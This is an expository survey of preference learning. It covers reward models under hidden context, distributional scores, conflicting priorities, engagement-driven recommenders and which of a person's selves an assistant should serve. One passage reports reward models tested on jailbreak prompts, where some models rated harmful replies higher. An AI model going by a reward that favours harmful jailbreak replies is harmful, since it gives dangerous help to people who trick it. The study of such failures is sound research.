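Suppose a writer compares three kinds of feedback on a short story: a frank critique (x), a gentle critique (y) and plain praise (z). In 60 percent of comparisons the writer judges by usefulness and ranks them x, y, z. In the other 40 percent the writer judges by how the feedback would feel to read and ranks them y, z, x. The table shows how often each kind of feedback wins.

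| | Against x | Against y | Against z | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank critique (x) | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Gentle critique (y) | 0.4 | | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Praise (z) | 0.4 | 0 | | 0.4 |

The writer prefers the frank critique to each rival 60 percent of the time. But if the learner gets equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting scores put the gentle critique 0.31 above the frank one and the praise 1.24 below the frank one. The fitted model predicts that the writer will prefer the gentle critique to the frank one 58 percent of the time, when they actually do so 40 percent of the time. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to give gentle critiques.

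No set of scores could fit these choices exactly. The odds in favour of x are 1.5 against both y and z, so y and z would need equal scores, yet y is always chosen over z.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) explain in *Distributional Preference Learning* why y comes first. At the best-fitting scores, the sum of each reply's predicted win rates against its rivals equals the sum of its observed win rates. A reply with a higher score has a higher predicted sum, so the scores must rank the replies in the same order as the sums in the table. Ranking by these sums is a voting rule called the Borda count, which gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. Here the voters are the writer's two standards, with 60 and 40 percent of the votes.

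Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but doesn't appear in the reward model's input. It can be who is judging, the day of the week, or the standard the judge has in mind. Their theorem therefore applies to one person whose standards change as well as to a crowd whose members disagree.

The result also depends on which questions the developer asks. The fitted scores would put x first if the writer compared x with y more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, or if the developer left out z.

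Putting the gentle critique first can be correct. If each standard's first, second and third choices are worth 2, 1 and 0, the replies' average values equal the sums in the table, and y has the highest. If the frank critique is instead worth 4 whenever the writer judges by usefulness, its average rises to 2.4 and it is clearly best. The writer's choices are the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons like these, however many there are. Whether an average is the right way to weigh the two standards is a separate question.

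The same comparisons also fit a writer with only one standard. Suppose the frank critique is always best by that standard but its merits take effort to see, while a gentle critique is obviously more useful than praise. This writer could produce almost the same win rates as the writer with two standards. In a similar example from Xing, the person picks the better option more often than not in every pair, but the fitted ranking is still wrong. A choice can be close to 50–50 because the replies are about equally good or because the difference between them is hard to notice, and comparisons alone are not enough to tell which. A helpful system should give the single-standard writer the frank critique, but it is less clear what it should give the other writer.

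Xing also found that votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two chatbots, break the rule about odds by more than sampling error would explain. But those votes came from many people, so they are not evidence that individuals change their standards. Repeated judgements don't settle the matter either. If the writer with two standards judged every pair twice, they would repeat their choice 68 percent of the time, the same rate as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Someone with one fixed ranking who picked the better reply 80 percent of the time would also match that rate.

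### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each reply. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability of preferring a to b is

P(a over b) = Φ([μ(a) − μ(b)] / √[σ(a)² + σ(b)²])

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The spread here represents hidden context, so it does not shrink to zero as the data grow.

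This version can fit the writer's choices almost perfectly. It gives the frank critique a wide spread and the other two narrow spreads, with y slightly above z. The frank critique then has the highest mean, which reverses the ranking from the single score, but it has the lowest score in bad cases. A system that maximises the mean would give the frank critique, and a cautious one would give the gentle critique.

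To test the method, the researchers used a dataset from Anthropic in which people had judged half the pairs of replies by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They measured the share of variation in scores that came from differences between replies rather than from hidden context. This share was 0.89 for a model trained on helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the mixture without labels showing which standard had produced each judgement.

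The researchers also tested the reward models on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A model that learned a single score from the combined data rated the harmful reply higher in 25 percent of pairs. A version that learned probabilities for ten possible scores did so in 32 percent of pairs when the researchers ranked replies by their mean score, but in 13 percent when they ranked replies by their score in bad cases. The improvement therefore came from ranking replies cautiously, which was possible because the model had learned a range of scores for each reply. The cautious version was slightly less accurate about helpfulness, at 66 percent compared with 68.

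The learner cannot infer the writer's two rankings from a spread of scores, because the method treats each reply's score as varying independently. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise comparisons cannot in general identify hidden types of judge, and that learners need rankings of three or more replies. For example, someone who splits 50–50 on every pair of replies x, y and z might alternate between the ranking x, y, z and its reverse, or between y, x, z and its reverse. Asking them to rank all three replies at once would show which pair of rankings they use.

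Stronger assumptions can also help. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) assumes that a judge switches between several Bradley-Terry models, which would explain circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The judge in that study was a language model, so how well the method works for a person is still unknown.

### Priorities that single cases cannot reveal

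Everything so far assumes that each standard can at least rank the replies to one prompt. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, drop this assumption. In their model, each of a person's priorities has a weight and is a complete ranking of decision rules, where a rule specifies what a system does in every case it might face. For example, someone might want a rule for emergencies to save as many people as possible, to protect their family, and to avoid harming one group more than others.

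In a comparison, the person judges a single case without knowing what the rule does in others. For some priorities this doesn't matter. For example, a rule that saves more people in this case is better by the first priority, whatever it does in other cases. Flanigan and Si call such priorities separable. They prove that models based on a single score, including Bradley-Terry, are the special case in which every priority is separable and the person is never undecided.

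Wanting a mix of lunches is a simple example of a priority that is not separable. Suppose someone wants kale at 60 percent of their lunches, and the loss of a plan is the squared difference between its share of kale and that target. For two lunches, the best plan is one kale and one donut, with a loss of 0.01. Two kales have a loss of 0.16 and two donuts 0.36. If the other lunch is a donut, choosing kale for this one reduces the loss by 0.35, while if the other is kale, choosing a donut reduces it by only 0.15. A person who gives both possibilities equal weight will therefore lean towards kale when asked about a single lunch. A learner that fits a score to these choices will serve kale every day, which is not what the person wants.

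In other cases, a person's comparisons don't reveal one of their priorities at all. Flanigan and Si describe a person dividing two equally useful goods between a relative and a stranger, who gives a weight of 0.9 to equal shares and 0.1 to helping family. Equality favours giving one good to the relative when the stranger is getting the other, and favours the stranger by the same amount when the relative is getting the other. These effects cancel, so only the family priority affects the person's choices, and the learner concludes that the relative should get both goods. By the person's own weights, giving both to the relative is worth 0.10, while giving one to each is worth 0.95.

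The learner has to ask a different kind of question, such as whether the person would prefer a rule that splits the goods. More comparisons or a better method of fitting them would not help, because the person would make the same choices even if equality had a weight of zero.

Most of Flanigan and Si's examples are about allocating goods, but their argument also applies to chatbots. Someone may want a chatbot to be equally critical of two political parties, but a pair of replies about one party doesn't show how the chatbot treats the other.

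### Conflict and indifference

Flanigan and Si also distinguish two reasons a person may be unable to choose. They add up the evidence for each option, with each priority contributing its weight times how strongly it favours that option. If both totals are small, the person is indifferent, as they might be about whether a runaway trolley should hit an old sandwich or a plastic bag. If both totals are large and nearly equal, the person is in conflict, as they might be about whether to save their mother or a thousand strangers.

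The Bradley-Terry model's prediction depends only on the difference between the evidence on the two sides. Suppose the evidence is 0.45 against 0.40 in one comparison and 0.06 against 0.01 in another. The difference is 0.05 in both, so with a noise parameter of 10 the model predicts that the person will pick the favoured option 62 percent of the time in each. With Flanigan and Si's thresholds set at 0.25, the first comparison is classified as a conflict and the second as indifference.

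Some evidence that people feel undecided comes from interviews in which 20 people each made three choices about who should receive a kidney. In the transcripts, Flanigan and Si found at least one sign of indecision from 18 of the 20 people. Eight people showed such signs in two or more of their choices. However, the signs included hedges such as "I guess" and "probably", which people also use when they have a clear preference.

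### What forced choices cost

When people have to choose anyway, they may fall back on a habit that the learner's model leaves out. Flanigan and Si simulated this with a task in which a rule picks one of five candidates. Each candidate had five features, and each of the person's priorities favoured one feature. The learner used a Bradley-Terry model of the person's choices and selected questions to be as informative as possible. They ran the simulation with 40 different sets of true weights and three ways of settling undecided cases.

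| How the person settles undecided cases | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows their most important decisive priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The losses, measured as shares of the utility at stake in the learned rule's decisions, were small on average, even though the error in the inferred weights was between 14 and 24 percent of the largest possible error. The learner usually picked a good candidate because it had the balance between features roughly right. But for some possible sets of candidates its choice was very poor, especially if the person had favoured candidates like themselves.

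In a second set of simulations, people could say they were undecided. When the learner used these answers, with both thresholds at 0.4, the total error in the weights, which can be at most 2, fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and to 0.014 after 100. A learner that forced a choice still had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, and one that threw away the undecided cases did worst, with an error of 0.34. The results were about the same whether people said which kind of indecision they felt or only that they couldn't decide.

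The advantage came from the extra information in undecided responses. When someone reports a conflict, we learn that their priorities nearly balance, which narrows down the weights more than a noisy choice does. Bad habits in forced choices could not explain the advantage, because the forced choices in this comparison followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The advantage disappeared only when the thresholds were so high that people were undecided about almost everything.

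These gains may be smaller with real people. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise, whereas real people might say they are undecided to avoid the effort of thinking. Flanigan and Si acknowledge this, and add that the benefit may depend on the learner choosing its own questions. The learner was also given the five features that mattered, and a developer usually wouldn't know them.

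For priorities that are harder to infer, Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe how they want the rule to behave, turning each description into a ranking of rules, and then using comparisons to estimate the weights. This would also preserve some of a person's reasons. De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that a utility number leaves those reasons out. Flanigan and Si have not yet tested their proposal, and translating someone's words into a ranking could introduce errors.

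### Training one model on both sides

Another approach is to train a language model to follow either of a person's contradictory preferences. In *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of dilemmas, each with responses for two opposed preferences, such as taking risks and avoiding them. Their method trains the model on both sides of a dilemma at once, with a description of the relevant preference in the prompt.

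A small model trained on only one side of each dilemma picked a matching response 85 percent of the time when the prompt described that side, but only 35 percent when it described the other. The paper's paired method raised these figures to 88 and 82 percent. Much of the improvement came from training on data from both sides, since ordinary fine-tuning on that data already gave 85 and 74 percent.

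The method works by giving the model the context, such as whether the writer wants useful or comforting feedback. The experiment supplied this information, but a learner that has only the writer's comparisons must work out which standard applies. Wang and colleagues also tried inferring the preference from examples in a person's history, but if the person switches back and forth, their history may not show what they want now.

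### When a single score is enough

Estimating a single score for each reply takes far less data than estimating a full account of someone's rankings. For ten replies to one prompt, a Bradley-Terry model has nine quantities to estimate, a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models has 19, and a mixture of all possible rankings has more than three million. Estimating the extra quantities wastes data if the person nearly always uses the same standard.

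Some conflict also does no harm to the ranking. In the feedback example, the single score puts the frank critique first as long as the writer judges by feeling in fewer than a third of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that the single score ranks replies by their average value if hidden context shifts each reply's value by an independent draw from the same distribution. Ordinary moodiness might meet this condition, but the writer's two standards don't, because switching to judging by feeling raises the value of gentle feedback and lowers the value of frank feedback at the same time.

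A single score can combine two standards if the prompt shows which one applies. In Anthropic's original data, most prompts in the helpfulness half were harmless, and most in the harmlessness half were attempts to get harmful replies. Reward models trained on both halves learned to tell the two kinds of prompt apart and score replies by the right standard. Siththaranjan and colleagues had to use a language model to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard to create a hidden conflict, so their jailbreak results are weaker evidence about ordinary training data.

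Developers also defend the single score as an approximation. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) accepts that preferences are often inconsistent, and uses a Bradley-Terry model to find inconsistent labels for people and language models to recheck. This is sensible when the inconsistency comes from carelessness. But if a person's standards really conflict, correcting or down-weighting their inconsistent judgements removes the evidence of that conflict. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) argues for combining the single score with separate scores for different objectives.

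It is much less clear how often one person's standards conflict. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found circular preferences in 4.7 to 15.3 percent of its tests, but the judges were language models. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructed circular preferences from ratings of real replies by using a different criterion, such as honesty or helpfulness, to compare each pair. This shows how such circles can arise but doesn't measure how common they are in people's judgements.

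Even a rare conflict between priorities can matter a great deal. The writer might want encouragement in almost every reply but complete frankness about a contract that would sign away the rights to their book. If the prompt doesn't make clear which of these they want, a score fitted to all their comparisons will mostly reflect the encouragement. In Flanigan and Si's simulations of forced choices, losses were likewise small on average and large in the worst case. The evidence therefore supports using a single score more for everyday replies than for rare, high-stakes decisions.

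## Recommender systems and users in two minds

A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or songs to show each user, usually by predicting what they will click on, watch or share. The system learns from how users respond as they scroll through a feed, where they face temptation at every item, unlike people comparing two chatbot replies. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that these systems mainly learn people's fast reactions, because fast reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements.

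### A user who keeps scrolling

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform that aims only to make users happy but treats time spent as a sign of value. None of the platform's mistakes therefore come from chasing profit. It errs like a host who refills an empty bowl when the guests, like Thaler's, would rather have it taken away.

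In the model, a user sees one item after another. Each item is worth v on average to system 2, the deliberate part of the user, while system 2 is interested, which it remains after each item with probability q. Each item also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. With probability p, an item catches system 1, the impulsive part, and the user continues to the next item even if system 2 wants to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the moreishness of the content, and they count only system 2's utility as the user's own.

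A session therefore has two phases. System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After it loses interest, the user can leave only when an item fails to catch system 1, so they see another p/(1 − p) items on average and lose W on each. Adding the phases gives

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to visit, and it correctly foresees both phases. If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away. The table uses an item value of 2 and a W of 1.

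| Content | q | p | Average session | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moreish | 0.9 | 0 | 10 items | 10 |
| Not moreish, interest lasts longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 items | 20 |
| Moderately moreish | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 items | 9 |
| Very moreish | 0.9 | 10/11 | 20 items | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.9 | 0.92 | User stays away | 0 |

Two of these users average 20 items per session. One wants all 20 and gains 20 units of utility. The other wants only 10, and the time lost on the next 10 cancels out the benefit. A single-reward learner, which assumes that p is 0, would infer a utility of 20 for both.

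If a platform starts from the first row and makes its content steadily more moreish, sessions grow from 10 items to 20, and then the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the value of p that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a utility of zero. This would explain why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

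Looking at the length of every session, rather than the average, helps only a little. The first 20-item user leaves after a single item 5 percent of the time, and the second 0.9 percent. But swapping p and q leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged, even when it greatly changes how much the user gains. Suppose each item is worth 21 units. A user with q at 0.95 and p at 0 wants 20 items on average and gains 400 units. A user with q at 0 and p at 0.95 wants one item, sits through an average of 19 more, and gains 1 unit.

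### When engagement and welfare rise together

Moreish content can still be good for the user. A science video with a funny presenter may be harder to turn off and more worth watching. Suppose q is 0.9 and the value of an item rises with its moreishness, as 2 + 0.4p. As p goes from 0 to 0.5, the average session grows from 10 items to 11, and utility also grows from 10 to 11. Beyond that point, the extra value no longer makes up for the unwanted items. Sessions keep getting longer, but utility falls, reaching zero when the average session is 23.7 items. A platform that tested small changes and kept whatever raised engagement would pass the point of highest utility without noticing.

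Engagement can be a misleading measure of welfare even when system 1 plays no part. A long series of tutorials might hold someone's interest for 20 items worth 1.2 each, giving a net utility of 4, when a shorter series of 10 items worth 2 each would have given 10. A gap between engagement and welfare therefore does not show that a user has two conflicting systems. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it is either more moreish than the best content or holds their interest for longer while being worth less per item. They also prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility.

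A site's layout matters as well as its content. When users choose from several previews, adding more gives system 2 a better choice but also makes it more likely that one will catch system 1. If each preview independently has a 10 percent chance of catching system 1, the chance that at least one of ten does is about 65 percent. A site that sets the number of previews to maximize engagement therefore tends to show too many, although Kleinberg and colleagues also construct a case where it shows too few.

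### Data that can separate the cases

The simplest remedy is to ask users how satisfied they are after a session. Satisfaction rises by 20 with each item for the user who wants every item worth 21, but falls by 1 with each item after the first for the user who wants only the first. More generally, Kleinberg and colleagues show that utility eventually rises with session length if q is greater than p, and eventually falls if p is greater than q. If it rises at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. Platforms have far less survey data than behavioural data, so the proposal is to use surveys to find out what kind of content they have, and then decide how far to trust engagement.

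A platform could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. One of the two 20-item users would say 20 items and the other would say 10. But minimising unwanted time would be a poor goal, since people who never visit have none. In the science video example, the best content for the user involves one unwanted item per session.

The number of visitors is informative too, because people differ in what else they could be doing. In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' examples, W varies evenly between 0.5 and 1 across the population, and more moreish content is also somewhat more valuable. When p is 0, everyone visits and sees 2 items on average. When p is 0.5, visitors see 3 items but only 80 percent of people visit, and when p is 0.8, they see 6 items but only 4 percent visit. A platform's operators would miss this fall in visitors if they measured only session length.

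Finally, a platform can change its design and see how users respond. A reminder to take a break acts like an item with no value that doesn't catch system 1. Suppose one item in ten is a break and breaks don't change system 2's interest. For the very moreish content in the table, the average session drops from 20 items to 15.6 and utility rises from 0 to 4.4. For the content in the first row, breaks slightly lengthen the session and reduce utility from 10 to 8.9. If many users leave at a break, the content is probably moreish. Users who choose to turn on break reminders provide similar evidence, much like people who ask for tomorrow's donut to be taken away. Autoplay can reveal differences between kinds of content, for example if it increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos.

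These inferences still need an assumption about how a break or autoplay affects people, and Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption cannot come from the data alone. The evidence from visitor numbers also depends on users foreseeing how long they will stay. A naive user who always expected to leave after ten items would keep coming back, so the platform's visitor numbers would not show the problem. The model also leaves out habits, which might bring people back to a site they no longer enjoy.

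### Return visits instead of time spent

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, developed the idea of learning from visits. In their model, each session makes another visit more likely for a while. The effect of a session that was merely moreish fades quickly, and the effect of a useful one fades slowly. The rate at which someone visits is

μ + Σ [a₁d₁ exp(−d₁t) + a₂d₂ exp(−d₂t)]

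where μ is a base rate, the sum runs over past sessions, and t is the time since each one. The numbers a₁ and a₂ are how many further visits a session triggers on average through system 1 and system 2. The effects fade at rates d₁ and d₂, with d₁ the larger.

Suppose the rates are 4 per day for system 1 and 1 per day for system 2. A gossip session triggers 0.4 further visits through system 1 and 0.1 through system 2, while a session of good journalism triggers 0.1 through system 1 and 0.4 through system 2. Both trigger half a visit in total, but at different times. Compared with a user who read journalism, a user who read gossip is about twice as likely to return immediately afterwards and about a quarter as likely to return two days later. To use this difference, a learner needs data on when people return, not just counts of minutes or visits.

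Agarwal and colleagues prove that return times can identify both effects if the two fade at different rates and the user sees a wide enough variety of content. What the user sees also must not depend on the timing of their earlier visits, which is hard to guarantee on a platform that updates the feed after every visit. They tested the method only on simulated users who followed the model. It recovered the true parameters, and recommendations based on the inferred utility served these users much better than recommendations based on engagement. But each simulated sample contained 1,000 sessions, and someone who opened an app ten times a day would take more than three months to produce that many.

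A modeller can use the data to separate a fast effect from a slow one, but labelling the slow one utility is the modeller's decision. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction. If someone came back every evening out of a compulsion they hated, the method would probably count them as a satisfied user.

### Users who teach the algorithm

Users can also change their behaviour to influence what they see next. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies a user whose system 2 decides whether to engage with an item and whose system 1 determines for how long. The algorithm maximises engagement and gradually infers what type of user it is serving.

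In one of Shirali's examples, someone wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Say the calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer's songs 8, but she listens to the singer for twice as long. If she always accepts what the algorithm plays, it will keep playing the singer. She can refuse the singer's songs, which gets her nothing this time but shows that she wants calm music. If her discount factor is γ, one refusal followed by calm music is worth 10γ/(1 − γ) and accepting the singer every time is worth 8/(1 − γ), so she should refuse if γ is above 0.8.

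Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many recommendations ahead she needs to look. With r(b) for the value of the better item and r(a) for the more tempting one, she refuses only if

1/(1 − γ) > r(b) / [r(b) − r(a)]

Here the horizon must be longer than 5. If the singer's songs were worth 9, it would have to be longer than 10, and the user would also gain less by refusing them. A user with a shorter horizon accepts the songs every time, so the algorithm keeps recommending them. The condition applies when most other users favour the singer. If enough of them want calm music, the algorithm recommends it from the start, and nobody has to refuse the singer's songs to get it.

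A button makes this easier, even if pressing it takes a little effort. Without the button, she can show what she wants only by giving up music she would have enjoyed. Clicking it shows what she wants while letting her still listen to some of the singer's songs. She has to accept them slightly less than half the time, since otherwise the singer would still produce more listening overall. If the effort of clicking lowers the value of her first step by 1 unit, that step is now worth almost 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 instead of 0, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5. The button helps less when the content is more gripping. If she listened to the singer for ten times as long as to calm music, she would have to refuse the singer's songs nine times in ten, and even an effortless click would reduce the horizon only to 4.6.

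This kind of behaviour creates a new problem for value learning. A learner that took her refusals at face value would conclude that she prefers silence to the singer, when the songs are worth 8 to her. To avoid this error, it would have to treat her refusals as attempts to teach it something. Shirali's algorithm can do this because the model assumes that the strategy of every type of user is known, and that users know what each item is worth to them. The results are theoretical. Shirali suggests that they also apply to chatbots, where an engineer who wants a quick answer has different interests from a provider that charges for each request.

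### Experiments on engagement and stated preferences

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, compared recommending what people actually want to read with recommending what they ideally want to read. They first asked 898 people how much they would actually want to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They used the answers to train models to predict both ratings for new people. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants responded to 42 of the articles and then received one recommendation from the remaining ten. It was either the article with the highest predicted "actual" rating, the one with the highest predicted "ideal" rating, or a random one.

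The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models disagreed. Participants could accept the recommended article or take a random one from the ten, but everyone later read the recommended article and rated it on scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
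| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People in the ideal group also said they would pay 19 percent more for the service. A learner given only the choices would have favoured the actual-preference model, which was more likely to recommend a paternity scandal than personal finance tips. Asking people did not settle the question either, because their reported enjoyment matched their choices but their sense of being better off did not. Participants read one article each and paid nothing, so it remains unclear whether they would stay with such a service for months.

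Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

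Participants in the audit rated the algorithm's tweets only slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, and rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. The algorithm's selection also contained more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24), and it left readers feeling worse about the other side. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. Extra time was therefore a poor guide to what users said they wanted, especially for political tweets, where users preferred the chronological feed's selection. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' view that the relationship between engagement and welfare depends on the content. But the audit covers a single moment on one platform, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

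### A feed guided by reflective preferences

Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, built a browser extension that lets people steer YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. Users write down what they want to see more of or avoid. While they scroll, the extension sometimes asks whether a video matches one of these preferences, or suggests a new one. For example, someone who watches several video game clips and then dislikes one might get a suggestion to avoid such clips. Barua and colleagues call the results reflective preferences, because people form them by thinking about their goals and what they have been watching.

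The extension also sends the same kind of signals that Shirali's user has to send herself. If fewer than 6 percent of recent videos match something the user wants more of, it searches for matching videos, then watches and likes them in a background tab so that YouTube's algorithm will recommend more. If that doesn't work quickly enough, it inserts videos directly into the feed. It also removes videos that the user wants to avoid.

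Fifteen people tried the system for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Eight used the full version. The other seven could write the same preferences on a separate page, but the extension didn't prompt them while they scrolled, and they had to ask for further adjustments themselves.

In the full version, 49.3 percent of videos matched something the user wanted to see more of, compared with 20.3 percent in the simpler one. These videos took up 58.7 percent of watch time in the full version and 21.0 percent in the simpler one. Users of the full version revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, while the other seven people made one revision in total. One of the seven forgot that the system was there. Users of the full version felt more in control of their feeds. They also gave higher ratings for time well spent, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance. The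 amount of content that users wanted to avoid did not differ significantly between the two versions.

The extension inserts matching videos, so part of the improvement was guaranteed. But the videos participants had asked for also took up a larger share of their watch time than of their feed. If their reflective preferences had conflicted with their impulses, they should have skipped many of these videos. One likely reason they didn't is that they mostly asked for topics, such as Beatles history or restaurants in New York, and seldom mentioned compulsive use. The study is therefore better evidence that people will refine their preferences if it takes little effort than that a feed can help them resist temptation.

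### Stated preferences have biases too

A learner that replaces clicks with survey answers still needs a behavioural model, because answering a survey is also behaviour. People may say they want serious journalism because they want to be the kind of person who reads it. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) points out that people often know the result of an intuitive decision, such as that one plate of nachos looks better than another, but not how they reached it. It recommends combining stated preferences with behaviour and other signals, including how quickly people interact with content, although Krajbich and colleagues' results make speed hard to interpret.

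Milli and colleagues found a different bias in ranking by stated preferences. They took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and built a new feed from the ten that person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other. Ranking by stated preferences might therefore leave people hearing even less from those they disagree with.

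Earlier work on Facebook by Agan and colleagues found the opposite for race and religion, where ranking by engagement showed people more of their own group than ranking by stated preferences did. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate. If so, a learner that correctly identified system 2's preferences would reproduce this bias. But Milli and colleagues' test had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so it may have lacked civil tweets from the other side that people would have welcomed.

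The researchers also tried a version of the feed that put less hostile tweets first when a person had rated tweets equally. This feed contained much less hostility towards political opponents and did not show people more tweets from their own side. Users had not asked for this rule, but the researchers added it because they thought a less hostile feed would be better.

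## Whose preferences the learner should serve

The researchers who ranked less hostile tweets first made that decision on their users' behalf. A learner can face the same kind of decision even if its model of a person is correct and it knows every parameter. For example, Tuesday's donut gives person A 4 units of pleasure at lunch and causes 6 units of harm on Wednesday. The present-biased version of A gives half weight to everything after the present, so A orders kale on Monday but wants the donut when Tuesday's lunch arrives. An assistant could take the donut off Tuesday's menu.

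In a single-reward model, the half weight is a bias. Without that bias, the donut is worth 4 − 6 = −2, so the assistant should remove it. In a multiple-self model, removing the donut helps Monday's self as much as it hurts Tuesday's, and the model doesn't determine which self the assistant should serve.

### The far-sighted self as the true self

Economists often side with the earliest self, here Monday's. Rasmusen (2012), in *Internalities and Paternalism*, calls this the precommitment criterion, because the best outcome is the one the earliest self would choose if it could bind all the later selves.

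Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe the argument for this view. Someone who decides a day ahead is at a distance from the donut, so it can't trigger the mental processes that make people lose self-control. They also describe the opposite argument, that people appreciate a pleasure properly only in the moment and over-intellectualise it from a distance. A's choices are consistent with both arguments. Asking A which self to trust doesn't settle the question, because A would have to answer before Tuesday's lunch. The answer would be another decision made at a distance, so relying on it would favour Monday's self. Shah's test for a bias, which offers A a pill, has the same weakness.

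Giving in to an impulse can also be worthwhile. In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) imagine a man called Joe, who cares about his health and appearance but also about small pleasures, such as a cream cake when he is hungry. He thinks people can stick too rigidly to their resolutions. In a cafeteria that displays cake prominently, he weighs all this and takes the cake. Later, in front of a mirror and no longer hungry, he regrets it. The philosopher Daniel Hausman had argued that regrets like this, together with a general concern for health, show that such a person really prefers fruit. Infante and colleagues reply that if Joe had brought too little money for the cake, he might equally have regretted having to eat the fruit.

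How much this objection matters depends on the model. If A's far-sighted self gives every date equal weight, the donut's 4 units of pleasure still count in full, and the harm outweighs them. But in Peysakhovich's model, system 2 has its own reward function, in which the donut is worth −1. A helper that serves system 2 gives A's enjoyment no value in itself and considers it only because going without the donut takes effort.

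Decisions made in advance can be unreliable too. In Read and van Leeuwen's study, employees were more likely to order an unhealthy snack for the following week if they ordered in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that this held even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day. People can also make reckless plans when a later self will bear the discomfort. In an example from Rasmusen, a person commits to climbing Mount Everest without oxygen in a year's time, just to boast about it at a party tonight. A helper following the precommitment criterion would hold them to it. The criterion can also favor a different choice when the date changes. On Tuesday, Tuesday's self is the earliest one left, so a helper that applied the criterion again would put the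 donut back.

A person's considered plans may also come from other people. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want from work, how much care they give others and how readily they obey. For example, someone might plan to give up a career to look after relatives because everyone expects it, and a sudden urge to refuse could be closer to what they want. In that case, a learner that always favored the plan over the urge would serve the relatives rather than the person.

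### Bargains between earlier and later selves

A helper could weigh the selves against each other instead of choosing one. Economists have methods for judging policies that help some people and hurt others, and Rasmusen applies them to the selves of a single smoker. The cost that smoking imposes on a later self is called an internality, by analogy with an externality, a cost imposed on someone else. The smoker has one self who can only plan, one who smokes and one who suffers for it. A's lunch has the same structure if we include Wednesday's self, who suffers the harm but makes no choice about it.

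| Change | Monday's self | Tuesday's self | Wednesday's self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the donut | +1 | −1 | +6 |
| Remove the donut, and Wednesday's self pays Tuesday's self 3 | +1 | +0.5 | +3 |

The most cautious rule, which forbids making any self worse off, would stop the assistant from removing the donut. It would also stop the assistant from bringing a donut to a canteen that had none, because Monday's and Wednesday's selves would be worse off. The rule therefore mostly preserves what the canteen already offers.

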